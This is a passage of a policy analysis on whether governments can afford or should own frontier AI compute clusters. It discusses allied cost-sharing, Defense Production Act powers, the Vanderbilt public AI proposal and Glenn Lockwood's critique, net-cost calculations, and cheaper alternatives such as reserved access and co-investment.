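The Congressional Research Service compared the Manhattan Project and Apollo with federal energy research after the oil shocks of the 1970s. Spending on that research peaked at only 0.1% of GDP. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each had one clear goal and the government as the customer, while energy research had several goals that sometimes conflicted, and its results had to sell on the market. AI is closer to energy research in both respects, because "human-level AI" is a much vaguer target than a bomb and companies already sell AI widely.

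Military importance doesn't have to lead to state ownership either. Bombers depend on electricity and jet engines, but most of the industries that supply these are private. Governments guard the particular designs that turn those industries' products into weapons. If armed forces mainly need general-purpose models adapted with secret data and tools, they can protect the data and tools and leave the data centres in private hands. This reasoning fails if a single model is the decisive weapon, as Aschenbrenner expects.

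The other main disagreement is about how suddenly the danger would become obvious. Aschenbrenner cites the precedent of March 2020, when Congress approved trillions of dollars within weeks. Belfield thinks governments are more likely to treat AI like climate change, as a long-term problem for which they use limited public money to attract private investment. Buying the AI companies at market price would cost trillions, and taking them without paying would face strong legal and political opposition. The Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* also calls a new Manhattan Project infeasible and recommends a partnership like the one that produced COVID-19 vaccines.

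### Sharing the cost with allies

National security priority buys less compute in a smaller economy. A country with a tenth of US output that spent 0.8% of GDP would have $24 billion a year, so it would need about 20 months to pay for a single gigawatt site. The obvious remedy is to pool money with other states, and Belfield compares a US-led allied partnership with private and purely national projects. The ranks below run from 1 (best) to 3 (worst).

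| What the project should be | Allied, led by the US | One country's | Companies' own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely accepted as fair | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Well protected against theft | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Careful to test AI before using it | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Free of pressure to race | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Unlikely to provoke a conflict | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Hard for its owner to abuse | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Likely to happen at all | 3 | 2 | 1 |

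These are one researcher's judgements, and the allied project's five first places may matter little if it is never built. Its financial advantage is that several governments and companies would share the cost. Belfield expects states to borrow for it, and lenders may charge less when the debt is spread across several treasuries. The nearest model is the F-35 fighter, in which partner countries contribute at different tiers and get access based on their tier. Belfield puts its development cost at $400 billion, comparable to the cost of a cluster for a run of 10²⁹ operations. The F-35 is also notorious for cost overruns, and the Manhattan Project cost about 15 times its first estimate.

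Pooling would give the smaller partners more access than control. Belfield expects the clusters to be in the United States and the US government to make the final decisions. Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, but the United States then denied them access to the bomb. Today's allies have more bargaining power because the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan hold essential parts of the chip supply chain. They could threaten to build their own project, and in 2024 the European Commission was reportedly considering proposals for €100 billion of AI research over five to seven years. Belfield regards a separate project as a distant second best, partly because the East Asian allies rely on the United States for their defence.

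### Directing compute by law

A government may also be able to use private compute without owning it. In the US, the main law for this is the Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War and gives the president two different powers over companies. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, calls the first "queue-jumping". The government buys what a company already sells, and its order goes ahead of everyone else's. Agencies use this power regularly, including for software. It seems well suited to ordinary cloud capacity, and the government would pay for the hours it used.

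The second power lets the president compel companies to accept contracts and allocate their services and facilities. The government would probably need something like this to clear a hyperscaler's other customers out of a cluster for 100 days. Presidents have barely used the power since the Korean War, apart from redirecting medical supplies during the pandemic. Courts might not accept that it covers products a company doesn't normally offer. CSET's *A DPA for the 21st Century* suggests that allocation may be better kept for emergencies. NDU Press (2025) notes that the law leaves unclear whether a company is liable to the customers it has to drop.

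Outright seizure is harder still. When President Truman took over steel mills during the Korean War to prevent a strike, the Supreme Court ruled against him.

The threat of these powers may be enough to get results, though it did not sway Anthropic. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Act against the company, which was refusing to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Anthropic kept refusing, and by April the Pentagon had blacklisted it. That dispute was over terms of use, and nobody has yet tested the Act on a request for a whole frontier cluster. When Rozenshtein wrote, Congress had extended the Act only through September 2026.

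## Does the spending gap show that public ownership is unaffordable?

A government may be able to afford a frontier cluster and still be unwise to buy one. Much of the policy debate is about whether buying one would be wise, although both sides often put it in terms of cost.

### The Vanderbilt proposal and Glenn Lockwood's reply

The *AI stack* is the chain of things an AI service depends on, from chips and data centres to models and applications. In September 2024 the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research group at Vanderbilt University, published *The National Security Case for Public AI*, in which Sitaraman and Pascal make a detailed case for a publicly owned stack in the United States. They want the government to build more data centres, train its own models in them and hire the people to run them. They think this would free the government from dependence on a few companies and fund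 work the market neglects, such as research on AI safety.

Glenn Lockwood, who worked in government supercomputing and later on AI training clusters at Microsoft, annotated the paper at length. In *A critique of the call for public AI*, he replies that the public sector cannot create its own version of what the AI industry has built. His experience in both sectors is unusual, but he now works for the data-storage company VAST Data, which gives him a commercial interest in the AI industry.

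Neither side gives a figure for the cost. Sitaraman and Pascal expect critics to call a public stack too expensive, and answer that it would complement private investment and that the government has managed large projects before, including Apollo. A public stack would also have no shareholders to pay. Lockwood rejects the Apollo comparison because nobody could make a profit from going to the Moon, whereas AI already improves profitable products. Lockwood also argues that training a parallel set of frontier models would be "really expensive, even by government standards", and would mostly duplicate existing infrastructure. This objection is about value for money, so it would apply even to a government with unlimited funds.

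The strength of the case for public frontier models depends on what the companies will share. Sitaraman and Pascal want public employees and independent researchers to build frontier models so that they can test them for safety. Lockwood considers competing with the largest companies for this purpose intractable and recommends building trust with them instead. Lockwood also asked for an example of a major technology company withholding a product from the government over a political disagreement. Anthropic's refusal in 2026 to lift its restrictions on military use comes fairly close, although the company had not simply cut off supply.

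Lockwood's main objection is staffing. Sitaraman and Pascal hope for "a more affordable mission-driven staff" that could build public systems and judge what contractors offer. Lockwood calls this absurd because competitive salaries would exceed the president's, and adds that slow decisions and weak sanctions for poor work drive ambitious people away. Grider (2025), in *From Leader to Fast Follower*, a presentation from Los Alamos National Laboratory, warns that staff there can double their pay without leaving home. Lockwood recommends having contractors run public facilities, but a contractor already runs Los Alamos for the government, so that model doesn't close the pay gap either.

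A government could afford the payroll. If 1,000 specialists earned $1 million each, an arbitrary figure but a high one for public employees, they would cost $1 billion a year, about a tenth of the bill for a one-gigawatt site. It would be harder to get a legislature to approve such salaries and to persuade people to stay.

Lockwood also doubts that government could move fast enough. It works by consensus, and Congress sometimes fails to pass a budget. At $10.5 billion a year, a gigawatt site that stood idle for a week would waste about $200 million. Congress could reduce this risk by appropriating money several years ahead. In Vanderbilt's follow-up, *The Global Rise of Public AI*, Sitaraman and Parek (2025) partly agree about speed. They compare the programmes of nine governments and name speed as the main benefit of contracting with private companies. But they expect a government that contracts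 everything out to lose the knowledge it needs to be a good customer.

### Buying the wrong machine

Lockwood's writing since 2024 is less discouraging about hardware. In his 2026 essay on high-performance computing, *HPC In An AI World*, the computer scientist Dan Reed called for public investment on the scale of the Manhattan Project or Apollo. In notes with the same title, Lockwood replies that computing is a commodity more like oil or gas. Lockwood also reports that some multi-billion-dollar AI supercomputers were obsolete before they came online, because the problem they were designed for became irrelevant during construction.

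*AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (Lockwood, 2026) gives the example of a very large model that OpenAI released in February 2025 and withdrew within months. It cost 15 times as much to use, per unit of text, as OpenAI's standard model. OpenAI's first reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, had impressed users far more. Lockwood infers from circumstantial evidence (the release dates and Microsoft's silence about a second giant machine) that OpenAI trained the reasoning model on a smaller, older machine. Lockwood also examined about two dozen recent training runs and found that developers now seem to prefer moderately sized models that take hours or days to train.

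If this is right, a competitive model needs much less compute than the size of the largest clusters suggests, which is consistent with Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models. Lockwood attributes the continued construction of giant clusters mostly to sunk costs. Sunk costs don't easily explain why Amazon and Alphabet plan to spend even more in 2027, though much of the new capacity may be for serving customers.

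Obsolescence remains a risk, and it may be worse for a public owner. When a company's training cluster turns out to be the wrong design, the company can use the chips to run models for its customers. A government could reuse its chips only if it also had customers, or many researchers waiting for computing time.

### Gross cost and net cost

A public owner could charge users, as the companies do, so the gross bill overstates what taxpayers would have to cover. On the other hand, raising a dollar in tax costs society more than a dollar, because taxes discourage some work, investment and trade. Economists call the total cost of raising one more unit of revenue the *marginal cost of public funds*. Putting these together gives:

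net yearly cost = (depreciation + operation + interest − user revenue) × marginal cost of public funds

Depreciation and electricity for a one-gigawatt site cost $10.5 billion a year, as calculated earlier. If the government writes off the $40 billion price evenly, its average balance is $20 billion, and interest at 4% adds $0.8 billion a year, for a total of $11.3 billion. If users pay half, the government pays about $5.7 billion. If each public dollar costs society $1.50, the net cost is about $8.5 billion a year.

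The interest rate, the share that users pay and the $1.50 are all illustrative assumptions. The table shows how much the last two matter.

| Share of cost paid by users | Left for the budget ($bn a year) | Cost to society at $1.50 per public dollar ($bn a year) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3 | 17.0 |
| Half | 5.7 | 8.5 |
| Four-fifths | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| All | 0 | 0 |

Estimates of the marginal cost of public funds for India range from 1.54 to 2.17. At the top of that range, a site that recovered half its costs would have a net cost of $12.3 billion, more than its full cost before any revenue. These estimates don't apply to other countries, because they depend on which taxes a government raises, how high the rates already are and how people respond to them. The multiplier also applies to roads and fighter jets, so it is a reason to demand larger benefits from every public purchase, not just compute.

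The user revenue is the least certain part. To recover half its costs, the owner could sell half its hours at full cost or all of them at half cost. Hours sold to paying customers aren't available to researchers for free, so a site that recovers nearly all its costs is mostly a state-owned cloud business. It would also carry the commercial risk, because the chips depreciate whether or not anyone rents them. Heatmap warns that data centres would lose value if their lease revenue disappeared.

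In more recent work from Vanderbilt, *After the AI Crash*, Ramzanali (2026) proposes turning this risk to the government's advantage by converting stranded data centres into a public cloud if the AI boom collapses. According to Vanderbilt Law School's *Congress Should Start Planning for a Potential AI Crash*, Congress could authorise agencies to buy the assets when their owners become insolvent. If a government bought a gigawatt site at half price, the yearly cost would fall to about $5.9 billion ($5 billion for depreciation, $0.5 billion for electricity and $0.4 billion for interest). But paying customers would probably be scarce after a crash. With no user revenue, the half-price site would cost the budget slightly more than a full-price site that recovered half its costs.

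### Is the frontier the right target?

Many public uses need much less than the gigawatt assumed in the calculations so far. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) estimates what Brazil or Mexico would need to train a usable model on 10 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. The study compares Nvidia's H100 chip with the older A100 for training runs of 90 and 150 days. It estimates a cost of $8–14 million with H100s and $19–32 million with A100s. A government that accepts a longer run can buy fewer chips.

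At the earlier price of $40,000 per H100, $14 million buys 350 chips and $8 million buys 200. Running 350 chips for 90 days, or 200 for 150 days, gives roughly 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the 10²⁶ in the earlier worked example. Renting the same computation at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $1.4 million, so a country that bought the chips would be paying mainly to be able to use them again. The study is a feasibility calculation, and neither country has tested it by training the model.

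A model of this size could be enough for services in languages that companies neglect. Sitaraman and Parek report that India's national programme includes plans for models in its indigenous languages, and that the United Arab Emirates has developed Falcon for Arabic speakers. They consider it an open question whether public models such as Falcon can stay competitive in the long term.

Some research suggests that developers with small budgets will eventually be able to do much more. MIT Sloan describes a simulation that compares a model trained on a fixed $1,000 budget with one whose compute budget grows 3.6-fold every year. The richer developer's lead peaks after about five years and then shrinks. But five years of a widening gap is a long time for a government that fears falling behind, and a small difference in measured performance could decide a commercial or military contest.

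In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the falling cost of reproducing older models is not enough to support the strong case for national capability. If the reason for owning compute is that depending on foreign frontier models is dangerous, cheaply reproducing a 2023 model removes little of that danger. The older model would keep basic services running if a foreign supplier withdrew, but that is a more modest and much cheaper aim.

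The affordability argument therefore has almost no force against a government that only wants a dependable model for schools, courts or tax offices.

### Influence for less than the full price

Governments have several ways to obtain compute, or some influence over it, without buying a whole cluster. The cheapest is to accept donations. Sitaraman and Pascal complain that the NAIRR pilot is not truly public because it depends on contributions from the dominant companies. Those donors strongly influence how much compute the pilot can distribute. Vouchers let researchers choose their supplier, but the money still goes to cloud companies, and the government owns nothing afterward.

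A government can also reserve time on private machines. Sitaraman and Parek describe how India's programme has arranged access to more than 18,000 chips from ten companies, which keep ownership and offer discounted rates for an initial 36 months. The programme gives priority to the lowest bidders, and critics fear that this encourages companies to supply old chips. India avoids construction costs and most of the risk of obsolescence, but it gives up some control over hardware quality and will have to renegotiate when the discounts expire.

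The state has a firmer claim on a machine when it pays part of the cost. Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the chip-maker AMD are both contributing to Lux, an AI supercomputer at the laboratory. A director at Oak Ridge calls this "a true co-investment model" in GovCIO Media & Research's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government Industry Partnership Model*, and says that the laboratory is not buying the machine in the usual way. A timeline from the Department of Energy (2026) lists Lux with two other partnership machines, Equinox and Solstice, which involve Oracle's cloud business and Nvidia. Such deals provide more computing power for a small budget, but a laboratory that shares the cost may also have to share time on the machine and accept its partner's choice of hardware.

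Governments can also contribute public land instead of money. According to Lockwood's working notes, the Department of Energy announced four sites in July 2025 where private partners could build AI data centres and energy projects. By default, the developer would own what it builds. AI Now Institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* favours banning data centres on federal land, but suggests that Congress could otherwise require them to be publicly owned and accountable. The government has the most leverage before it signs a lease, but if its conditions are too demanding, developers can build on private land or abroad.

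Owning shares in a company gives a government influence over much more than one machine. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End*, counts equity stakes, subsidies and the allocation of compute among the ways nationalisation begins, and thinks it has already begun. The drawback of owning shares is that the state acquires an interest in the company's profits. In the United Arab Emirates, members of the royal families invest in AI projects and also head government agencies, and Sitaraman and Parek find it hard to tell whether decisions there serve the public or the investors.

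None of these arrangements would let a government train whatever it liked on a frontier cluster at short notice. It would need ownership or a very strong contract to do that. But most users of public compute are scientists who need a share of a machine for a limited time, and reliable access and fair terms matter more to them than ownership.

### What science would give up

If a government pays for compute by cutting other programmes, it doesn't need new taxes, but it gives up whatever those programmes would have achieved. The United States seems more likely to do this than to raise new taxes, since the $5 billion pledged for AI in science is to come from existing agencies.

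A gigawatt site costs $11.3 billion a year before user revenue, more than the NSF's entire $9 billion budget. Even if users paid half, the remaining $5.7 billion would take more than 60% of the NSF's current budget and exceed the roughly $4 billion that would remain after the proposed 55% cut. Funding the site from the science budget would therefore displace most of the research it was meant to support.

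The loss could be large. *The Returns of Government R&D*, a study of research appropriations quoted in Lockwood's notes, attributes a quarter of US business productivity growth since the Second World War to government-funded research and concludes that non-defence research is substantially underfunded. Cheap access to AI might make each remaining scientist more productive, but the gain would have to be very large to make up for losing half of the grants.

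AI clusters also can't handle all scientific computing. Many simulations need high-precision arithmetic, one of the areas where Lockwood thinks government machines still have a distinct role. Most of a cluster's cost is also fixed once the government has bought it. Lockwood complains that science budgets swing by as much as 8% from year to year. When a budget falls, the depreciation and interest on the chips stay the same, so the savings have to come from grants and the staff who run the machines.
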